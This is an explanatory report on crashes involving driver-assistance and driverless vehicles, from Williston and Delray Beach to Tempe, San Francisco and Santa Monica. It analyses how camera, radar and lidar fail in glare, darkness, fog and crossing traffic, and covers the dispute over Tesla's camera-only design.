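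The trailer therefore did not have to look like a vehicle. The truck's late entry into the lane could explain late braking, but the car's log shows no detection at all. Apparently, at least one sensor, or the software that interpreted its data, failed to register a very large object. Two plausible reasons are that the trailer's white side blended into the sky and that the software discarded the radar echo. Mobileye said such systems were not designed for crossing vehicles, which helps buyers know what to expect but does not fully explain why this one failed to react.

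One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what the Tesla would have done if a different vehicle had crossed in the same place.

| Explanation | Dark trailer at the same height | Ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| The camera could not separate white paint from bright sky | Probably brakes | Probably brakes |
| The software treated the radar echo as an overhead sign | Does not brake | Depends on how well the radar judges height |
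| The system could not handle crossing traffic | Does not brake | Does not brake |

In NHTSA's track tests, the Model S did not respond effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path, a situation close to that of an ordinary car crossing the road. Low contrast cannot explain that result unless the dummy also blended into its background. Crossing movement seems to have been enough to make the system fail without a white trailer or a bright sky. Low contrast may still have made the truck harder to detect at Williston, but the car could have missed it even with better contrast.

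This comparison is limited because the car could brake for unclassified objects only with cruise control on, and NHTSA did not make clear whether it was on when the dummy crossed. The agency also did not say whether the test car had the software that Tesla said it had introduced in January 2016. Repeating the crossing tests with cruise control on and that software installed, using a dark trailer and a white one, would have tested Tesla's account much better.

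### Unforeseen, or left out?

Designers had foreseen crossing traffic but did not design their systems to detect it. The best evidence is the track research published in 2011, which revealed the problem before the crash and so could not have been shaped by the later dispute. Mobileye's plan to add this capability in 2018 also shows that the company knew it was missing. The NTSB likewise concluded that the Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

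Musk's explanation, if correct, also supports this classification. Engineers who make software discount echoes that resemble overhead signs accept that it may sometimes discount a real obstacle. Tesla soon set out to change this. In mid-July, Musk wrote that the company was working on using the existing radar "decoupled from camera", as reported in *Tesla is Rethinking Its Radar System to Better Prevent Crashes* (Morris, 2016). In September, he said that radar, together with data pooled from Tesla's cars, would solve the problem of false alarms from signs. Fortune (2016) reported that he was confident the new system would detect and brake for "anything metallic or dense". These plans show that Tesla understood the risk in its earlier design by the summer of 2016, but not how well it had understood that risk before the crash.

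Low contrast is the only part of the explanation that Tesla might not have foreseen. White trailers and bright days are both common, so it would be surprising if nobody at Tesla had considered them together. But neither agency reported whether the engineers had considered the combination, and only Tesla's design records could show whether they had.

There is therefore strong evidence that crossing traffic was a known gap in the design. The evidence that this gap alone kept the Tesla from braking on 7 May is weaker, because nobody has established what the camera and radar each registered in the final seconds before the collision.

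## Later crashes that repeat or contrast with Williston

If the Tesla at Williston failed because the trailer was white against a bright sky, a Tesla should have had a better chance of detecting a truck that crossed under a dim sky. Nobody tested this on a track, but a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, less than three years later provided a close comparison. Other crashes since 2016 bear on darkness and blocked views. In one of them, in Tempe, Arizona, the car recorded far more about what its sensors detected than the Tesla did at Williston.

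### Delray Beach: another truck, before sunrise

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph when a truck came out of a farm's private road on the right. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The car's driver did not brake or steer away. The Tesla hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver, and the car coasted about 1,680 feet.

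A calculation from the date, time and place puts the sun about 7 degrees below the horizon, nearly half an hour before sunrise, with the brightest part of the sky to the car's left rather than ahead. A bright sky cannot explain this crash. Dim light can also cause low contrast, so light may have played some part, but the conditions were nearly the opposite of those Tesla described in 2016. The NTSB's summary mentions nothing that blocked the view of the truck.

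The Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* quotes the NTSB's report, which says Tesla told investigators that Autopilot's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck in some camera frames and lost it in others, whereas the Williston log shows no detection at all. Intermittent detection can be almost as dangerous as none, because software needs a run of detections to work out where an object is going.

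Tesla also told the NTSB that it had not designed the car's forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. This statement is much plainer than anything Tesla published after Williston. The Model 3 was a newer car, built after Tesla and Mobileye had stopped working together, and Musk had hoped to make better use of the radar, but its emergency braking was still not designed to respond to crossing traffic.

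The road was outside Autopilot's stated conditions. Before using the automatic steering for the first time, the driver had to accept a message saying Tesla had designed it for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that the NTSB counted about 34 intersections and private driveways along a five-mile stretch of the highway. That is one every 780 feet on average, so at 69 mph the Tesla would have passed one about every eight seconds.

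The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the collision and automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short a time to trigger a warning. The 2016 update that disabled Autopilot after repeated warnings could not have helped him, because he received none. A block on using Autopilot on that road would have left him steering the car himself.

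The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It found that Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system contributed, as did NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits. The NTSB had asked for both the limits and a method of checking them after Williston. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) reported that NHTSA had no plans to develop a specific method. Tesla had replied that such limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where to use them. SAE International's scheme does leave that decision to the driver, but the system still has limits, and Tesla had displayed one of them on the screen.

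The same letter describes the circumstances at Delray Beach as "very similar" to those at Williston. In 2016 Tesla had called the way its car struck the trailer "extremely rare". A second Tesla went under the side of a trailer at highway speed within three years. This weakens even that narrow claim but does not disprove it, since two crashes could still be very few for the distance driven on Autopilot. By 2019, however, Tesla knew about the danger of crossing traffic and had left it unmodelled.

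A Florida trial judge allowed the driver's estate to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not changed its technology despite knowing the risk of cross-traffic accidents. An appeal court reversed that decision in February 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, reasoned that Tesla did not have to answer for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist". The estate had alleged that other manufacturers offered effective emergency braking in cheaper cars from 2015. Florida law requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter before a jury may award punitive damages, so the ruling does not establish that the omission was reasonable by ordinary standards.

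### Tempe: a woman the sensors tracked for five seconds

A year before the Delray Beach crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. The software did all the driving along mapped routes, while an employee in the driver's seat watched for mistakes. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

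Darkness alone does not seem to explain the crash, because the road had street lighting. Police found five of the six nearby lamps working, and the closest stood 47 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the woman becomes visible on the car's forward video only about two seconds before the impact, beginning with her white shoes. She was wearing a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors on its wheels. But investigators who went back at the same time of night could see considerably more than the video shows.

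The car also had radar and lidar, which need no outside light. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Nothing blocked either sensor's view of her. The log records how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
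| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
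| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its label. For instance, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to move along a lane. If it had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, two of them a second apart would have shown that she was heading towards the car's path.

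Labelling her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber's car had enough time to stop. Its software could brake at up to 0.71 g in normal operation and had to build up that force gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software therefore had about 3.5 seconds after the first radar detection to recognise the danger and still stop short of the woman.

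When the software predicted a collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, and the point of impact was about 73 feet away. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would more likely have hit the pedestrian at low speed. But Uber had not designed the software to brake that hard, or to brake at full force only to make a collision less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

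The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform at night. But the results suggest that braking as late as 1.4 seconds before the impact could have saved her.

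Darkness may still have contributed. Every change of label in the NTSB's table came from radar or lidar data, and a clear daylight image might have helped the software recognise a person. But darkness cannot explain why the software kept discarding positions it already had, or why it waited a second before responding to a predicted collision. Uber later changed both parts of the design, so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could brake at its maximum permitted force to soften a collision.

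The car was well within the conditions Uber had set for it. The company allowed tests in Tempe at up to 45 mph, on mapped urban and rural roads, in most weather and at any hour. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians were also to be expected there. Signs on the median told people not to cross, and a later count found 66 pedestrians in a day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations. One of these was that the design did not properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which was another foreseen condition.

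Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, but none of these involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Phone records show she was streaming a television programme. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision, which is further evidence that the road was not too dark to see her.

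### San Francisco: a woman beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman in San Francisco after dark. Carrier Management (2024) reports that a vehicle in the next lane, one car length ahead, had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi then moved off again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

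The taxi had very little time to avoid hitting the woman, and an attentive human driver might have hit her too. The dragging is more revealing, because Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced it to several errors by the system, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and had its own position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving towards the side of the street when it should have made an emergency stop.

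Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is the wrong response when someone may be under the car. Here the car's own body was the obstruction, because it hides much of the ground beneath it from the sensors. More light would not have changed that. But a car can stay still without detecting the person underneath. If its software has detected someone just ahead, registers an impact and then has no evidence that the person has moved clear, there is good reason to keep the car where it is.

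In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and GM told federal regulators that the cars would now remain stationary in similar cases, as Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press. One vehicle rarely throws a pedestrian in front of another, so engineers might not have planned for that sequence. But they could have planned for a person ending up under the car, however it happened.

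The taxi appears to have been inside its operational design domain, since Cruise held driverless permits at the time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

That dispute also affects the quality of the evidence. Koopman (2024), an analysis of the crash and its aftermath, draws mainly on two documents that Cruise commissioned: a 109-page report from a law firm, much of it about who knew what and when, and a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis by Exponent. The technical findings are detailed and unflattering to the company, which makes them more credible, but outsiders cannot check all the data behind them.

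### Santa Monica: a child between stopped cars

The most recent case happened in good light. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, in clear, dry weather, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The taxi, approaching at 17 mph, braked and struck her with the right side of its front, so she had almost cleared its path.

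NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's inquiry, says that the girl ran from behind a double-parked vehicle. The NTSB's account is probably the better guide to how the vehicles were positioned, because it came later and draws on video from a school camera and from the taxi. In both accounts, a large vehicle hid the child until she was close to the taxi's path.

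Waymo says the car detected the girl at once and slowed from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting her, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Nothing published so far contradicts this. Slowing that much at 0.7 g takes about 12 feet and 0.7 seconds. At Williston, by comparison, the truck was in view for up to ten seconds. No camera, radar or lidar on the taxi could have detected the girl through a Suburban, so better sensors would have given it little extra time.

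Waymo also argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If the human and the taxi braked equally hard, the difference between 14 mph and the taxi's 6 mph comes entirely from the human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later, which is a plausible delay. But the comparison depends on Waymo's own computer model, which the company has since replaced. According to a June 2026 news report, the new model's biggest improvement is that it can reproduce how a human drives in the run-up to a crash (*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026).

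The taxi's approach matters most here. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more road (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). If the taxi had been travelling at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her.

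The taxi was a Level 4 vehicle and appears to have been inside its operational design domain. Children stepping out between cars near a school are among the most foreseeable road hazards, and nothing suggests that Waymo had left them out of its design. It is unresolved how much the software should slow down when it cannot tell whether a child is there. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, and the NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause.

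### Reading the cases together

These crashes drew attention because someone was hurt, and choosing cases that way can mislead. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes of cars using partial automation and found a distracted driver in every one. This doesn't mean that everyone who uses Autopilot is distracted, because attentive drivers are less likely to crash and so to be investigated.

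The Delray Beach crash shows that the failure at Williston could happen again with a different model of car and in different light. The Tempe crash shows that a car can hit someone its sensors have tracked for more than five seconds. Like Williston, these two crashes don't show how often such failures happen. The four cases also don't show that light seldom matters, because they leave out the low-visibility crashes that led NHTSA to investigate FSD.

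| Case | Light | Blocked view | What the sensors registered | Inside stated conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Before sunrise | None reported | Truck, but not consistently | No, the road had cross-traffic |
| Tempe, 2018 | Night, with street lighting | No | Woman, from 5.6 seconds before impact, under the wrong labels | Yes |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Night | Yes, by the car itself after the impact | An impact, but not where the woman was | Apparently |
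| Santa Monica, 2026 | Clear daylight | Yes, by stopped vehicles | Child, as soon as she emerged, according to Waymo | Apparently |

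## Why light defeats some sensors and not others

In Tempe, the test car's radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible on its forward video. A camera is a passive sensor that records only light from other sources, such as the sun, a street lamp or the car's headlights. Radar and lidar are active sensors that emit their own radio waves or laser light, so darkness makes little difference to them. Glare, fog and crossing traffic are more complicated because each affects the three sensors for different physical reasons.

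### Too few photons

Light reaches a camera as separate particles, called photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one picture to the next, even when nothing in the scene changes. Engineers call this variation photon noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *N* ÷ √*N*, or √*N*. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, so the noise is 1% of the signal. With 100 photons, the ratio is 10 and the noise is 10%.

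To find an object, software needs a difference between the object and its background that stands out from this noise. Contrast expresses that difference as a fraction:

contrast = (target − background) ÷ background

Suppose a coat reflects 10% less light than the hedge behind it, a contrast of −0.1. By day, a pixel showing the hedge might collect 10,000 photons and one showing the coat 9,000. The difference of 1,000 photons is ten times the noise. At night, the same pixels might collect 100 and 90, and the difference of 10 photons is no larger than the noise.

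Software can recover some of this loss by averaging neighbouring pixels, since an average over 100 pixels has a tenth of the noise of a single pixel. This works best for objects that fill a large part of the picture. If each pixel covers 0.03 degrees, a person 20 metres away fills nearly 8,000 pixels, but the same person at 150 metres fills only about 140. Darkness therefore shortens the distance at which a camera can detect a person, which matters most at high speed.

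A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A 20-millisecond exposure collects four times as many photons as a 5-millisecond one and doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. But a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during the longer exposure, instead of 2.5, which is enough to smear the bicycle's frame into the background.

### Too much light

Pixels can also fill up. Extra light doesn't change a full pixel's reading, so everything brighter comes out the same white. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and faintest levels it can record in one picture. Engineers usually give it in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio, so 1,000 to 1 is 60 decibels and 1,000,000 to 1 is 120.

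A night scene can require a camera with the full 120 decibels of range. An oncoming headlamp might have a brightness of 100,000 candelas per square metre, while a dark coat beside the road has 0.1. In a camera with a range of 60 decibels, an exposure short enough for the headlamp leaves the coat black, and one long enough for the coat turns a large area around the headlamp white. Many car cameras widen their range by combining short and long exposures, although a moving object will be in a slightly different place in each. Waymo (2026) says its newest cameras can recover detail from deep shadow while high beams shine straight at them, but gives no figure in decibels.

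A wide dynamic range does not remove glare, because much of the damage happens in the lens before the light reaches a pixel. Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, trace this "veiling" glare to stray light scattered by imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. On spacecraft cameras, hoods and anti-reflective coatings reduce stray light but cannot eliminate it while the light source is in or near the field of view, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025). A car's camera usually also sits behind a windscreen, and dirt on the glass scatters more light.

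Suppose a pixel showing a pedestrian collects 400 photons and one showing the road behind collects 200. The contrast is 1, and the difference is about 14 times the noise. If scattered light from a low sun adds 10,000 photons to each pixel, the counts become 10,400 and 10,200 and the contrast drops to 0.02. The difference is then only about twice the noise, because the scattered light adds noise too. If the pixels fill up at 10,000 photons, both record the same value and the pedestrian disappears from that part of the picture.

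### The white trailer, in numbers

Tesla described the Williston crash as involving a white trailer against a bright sky, and the same formula gives some idea of whether this could explain a missed detection. The brightness of a matt surface is the light falling on it, multiplied by the fraction it reflects and divided by π. With the sun about 45 degrees up and behind the Tesla, the side of the trailer might have received 80,000 lux. White paint that reflects 80% of this would have a brightness of roughly 20,000 candelas per square metre. These values and the others below are illustrative, since nobody measured the brightness of the scene.

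| What the camera compares | Target (cd/m²) | Background (cd/m²) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| White side against clear blue sky | 20,000 | 8,000 | +1.5 |
| White side against bright, hazy sky | 20,000 | 18,000 | +0.11 |
| Shaded underside against sunlit road | 300 | 2,500 | −0.88 |

Photon noise in daylight is around 1%, well below the contrast of even the faint edge against a hazy sky, so a sensor with enough range would have recorded the edge. Software that looks for strong edges might still have ignored it, as it has to ignore the edges of clouds. Or the camera might have set its exposure for the much darker road. If its pixels saturated at 8,000 candelas per square metre, the trailer and even a clear blue sky would both have come out pure white.

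Tesla's explanation is therefore physically possible, and overexposure makes it more plausible than the trailer's white colour alone would. But neither the colour nor overexposure would have hidden the dark band under the trailer, which would have contrasted strongly with the road in any of these conditions. To detect the trailer from that band, a system would have had to recognise a shadow with wheels at each end as an obstacle.

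### Why a crossing truck can resemble a road sign

Radar finds an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, which is 0.67 millionths of a second for an object 100 metres away. It finds speed directly from a single measurement, using the Doppler effect, the change in pitch a listener hears when a siren passes. A car radar that transmits at 77 gigahertz and approaches an object at 33 metres per second (74 mph) receives an echo about 17 kilohertz higher than the signal it sent.

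The Doppler effect registers only movement along the line between the radar and the object. Suppose a car travelling at 33 metres per second is 100 metres from a truck that is crossing the road at 7 metres per second. When the truck is straight ahead, its movement is entirely sideways, so the radar measures a closing speed of 33 metres per second, the same as for a bridge. When the truck is still 10 metres to one side of the car's path, its movement adds only 0.7 metres per second. By contrast, a car ahead travelling at 25 metres per second gives a closing speed of 8 metres per second, which no fixed object ahead could produce.

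The software subtracts the car's own speed from each measurement and treats anything close to zero as stationary. Most stationary echoes on a highway come from signs, bridges, barriers and metal covers in the road. If a car at 108 km/h passes under one sign or bridge every kilometre and mistakes 1% of them for obstacles, it will brake for no reason about once an hour. Engineers therefore filter out many stationary echoes or require other evidence before the car brakes for them.

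This filter would also remove a stopped car, so designers need a way to keep it from discarding real obstacles. The 2015 Tesla used its camera to confirm them. That suited the car's braking system, which Tesla described in its reply to NHTSA's 2016 inquiry as designed for slow, decelerating and stopped vehicles "moving in the same general direction".

Height could distinguish a trailer from an overhead sign, but radar measures height poorly because of its long wavelength. A radar beam's angular width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the size of the antenna. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so an antenna 5 centimetres tall gives a beam about 4.5 degrees high, which covers almost 8 metres at a distance of 100 metres. A trailer and an overhead sign both fit inside it. Newer "imaging" radars combine many small antennas to get a sharper picture, and Waymo says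 its imaging radar tracks the size of objects as well as their distance and speed.

Even an older radar could in principle have detected the crossing movement by tracking the truck's direction from the car. A truck moving sideways at 7 metres per second, 100 metres away, changes direction by about 4 degrees every second, while a sign straight ahead stays in the same direction. To use this difference, the software has to keep following an echo that its speed filter has marked as stationary. The physics of radar made crossing trucks harder to recognise, but the designers chose to discard such echoes.

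Radar works in fog because of its long wavelength. Fog droplets are typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, hundreds of times smaller than the radar's wavelength, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Fog scatters visible light strongly because the light's wavelength is much shorter than a droplet.

### What weakens lidar

Lidar works as well at night as by day, and often slightly better, but fog affects it at least as badly as it affects a camera. Suppose only 5% of a beam gets through 100 metres of fog. Daylight from an object 50 metres away crosses the fog once to reach a camera, and about 22% of it gets through. A laser pulse has to travel there and back, 100 metres in all, so only 5% gets through. For an object 100 metres away, the figure for the laser falls to 0.25%. Droplets and dust close to the car also send back echoes. The software can discard some of these because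 they arrive too early to have come from a solid object farther away, but it can't filter a camera's image this way.

Sunlight adds stray photons to the lidar's detector, as glare does to a camera, though a filter that passes only the laser's colour blocks most of them. Lidar can also produce its own glare when a strong reflection scatters inside the sensor. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) presents software to remove this glare and notes that older lidars used spinning designs partly to avoid it. The researchers had not yet tested their method in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger, and warned that dust, condensation or scratches might make it less accurate. Waymo has evidently had this problem on the road, since it redesigned its latest lidar to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs.

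Distance also limits lidar, because its separate beams spread apart as they travel. The best roadside lidar used in *RESOLVE* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, which puts neighbouring beams about 0.35 degrees apart. At 90 metres that is a gap of 56 centimetres, so a standing adult would return about three rows of points. The cheapest has 16 beams over 30 degrees, and at the same distance its gaps are more than 3 metres, wide enough for a person to stand between two beams without returning an echo. The 128-beam model's quoted range of 90 metres is for a surface that reflects at least 10% of the light, and a very dark coat may reflect less.

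Thermal cameras do not need outside light, because they record the heat that objects give off. A person whose clothes are at 25°C radiates about a third more heat than a road at 5°C, with or without street lighting. Headlights and a low sun interfere with thermal cameras much less than with ordinary ones. However, the contrast can vanish on a summer evening, when the road is as warm as the person. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared they detect, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, and thermal images usually have far fewer pixels than ordinary ones. Thermal cameras would help most with detecting people and animals at night and would do little to identify a trailer.

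### What happens when sensors disagree

Each sensor does worse than another in some conditions, which is the argument for using several. How much this helps depends on the rule the car uses to turn their outputs into a decision. Suppose two sensors miss real hazards with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their errors are independent. The car misses a fraction 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) of hazards if it brakes only when both sensors detect one, and *m*₁ × *m*₂ if it brakes when either does. For false alarms, the two formulas swap places. The table uses the same invented rates as the earlier example, 5% misses and 1% false alarms for each sensor, and adds a third sensor.

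| Rule for braking | Hazards missed | False alarms in harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.73% | 0.03% |

With three sensors, a majority rule reduces both misses and false alarms. The choice of rule matters even more in bad light. If glare raises the camera's miss rate to 40% while the radar's stays at 5%, a car that requires both sensors to detect a hazard misses 43% of hazards, while one that accepts a detection from either misses 2%.

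All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is rarely completely true. Suppose each sensor still misses 5% of hazards, but 2% of hazards are of a kind that both always miss, and the rest of their misses are independent. If detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses about 2.1% of hazards, more than eight times the 0.25% it would miss if all the misses were independent.

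A crossing truck could defeat both the camera and the radar on the 2015 Tesla, even though the two sensors used different physics, because their designers had prepared both for rear-end collisions. Different sensors protect against shared failures only if their software also covers different cases.

A common way to combine sensor measurements is to give more weight to those with smaller expected errors; few modern systems use a simple vote. If a camera puts a van 60 metres away, give or take 6, and a radar puts it at 50 metres, give or take 1, the best combined estimate is about 50.3 metres, because the radar's smaller error gives it 36 times the weight. In newer cars, a neural network learns how to combine the measurements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Any weighted system can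 misjudge the errors. If the software still uses a small expected error for the camera when the sun has washed out its picture, the combined estimate can be worse than the radar's alone.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and has never fitted lidar to the cars it sells. Musk defended this in an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati. He argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of "sensor contention", asked "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?", and wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

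The arithmetic above partly answers Musk's question. The car doesn't have to choose between the sensors, because combining them should work better than using either alone if their errors are well estimated. But his objection is stronger against the radar that Tesla actually had, which could not tell a trailer from a sign. Such a radar's readings often conflict with the camera's, and its errors are hard to predict. If engineers give it too much weight, they get phantom braking, and if they give it too little, they gain almost nothing from it. In 2021 Musk accepted that high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, recalls that remark and notes that several are now on the market. Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers had tried to persuade him to keep the radar.

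Musk also claimed in the post that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, though not yet with paying customers. By February 2026 Waymo described a growing network of freeways where its cars drove with nobody at the wheel.

Tesla's most specific technical claim is about glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked Musk how a car with only cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind Tesla's cameras, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). An ordinary camera passes its data through an image processor, which adjusts brightness and colour so that the picture looks right to people. Musk said this step adds noise and washes out pictures taken towards the sun. He said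 Tesla's software skips it and works from the "direct photon count", the raw reading of each pixel, which lets a car drive almost straight at the sun and see in what looks like total darkness.

The idea behind this is sound. A processor that reduces a picture to 256 brightness levels can merge two shades that the sensor recorded as different, and a neural network doesn't need a picture that looks good. Some figures support the idea, but they come from a weak source, a vendor's blog post. Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points* reports that a January 2022 update gave one of Tesla's networks raw data with 1,024 levels instead of processed images with 256. Recall, the share of real objects that the network finds, reportedly rose by 3.9%, and precision, the share of its detections that are real, by 1.7%. The network detected static objects, and the figures are for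 its overall performance, not for its performance in glare.

But raw data cannot restore what the sensor never recorded. In the earlier example of the pedestrian in low sun, stray light reduced the contrast from 1 to 0.02 before any processing. Photon counting would keep that 2% difference, which careful software might still use if the pedestrian filled enough pixels. It could not recover detail from pixels that were already full, and it would not reduce the scattering in the lens or on the windscreen. It also would not help in fog, where the light from a distant object never reaches the camera. Musk claimed much less for fog, saying that the cars see as well as people do or slightly better. Earlier in the same call, he said that cameras with neural networks would have the same strengths and weaknesses as eyes with brains.

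Outsiders cannot easily check how well photon counting works. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on it in July 2025 that included data captured in low visibility. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked contents secret because they would help competitors. Eight months later, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) stated that the camera-based system's performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. The agency did not yet know which cars had photon counting, so its finding does not show that the technique fails.

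NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the evidence that would settle much of this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, it requested test results for photon counting, the software versions that use it, and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras alone, though little can be inferred about the document's contents from its title. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to supply the test results and the material on radar.

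Tesla's critics begin with the physical limits of cameras. According to IT之家, Sterling Anderson, who ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016 and is now chief product officer at General Motors, said in October 2026 that cameras cannot see through thick fog or measure instantaneous speed the way radar can. He added that radar is cheap, so there is little reason to leave it out.

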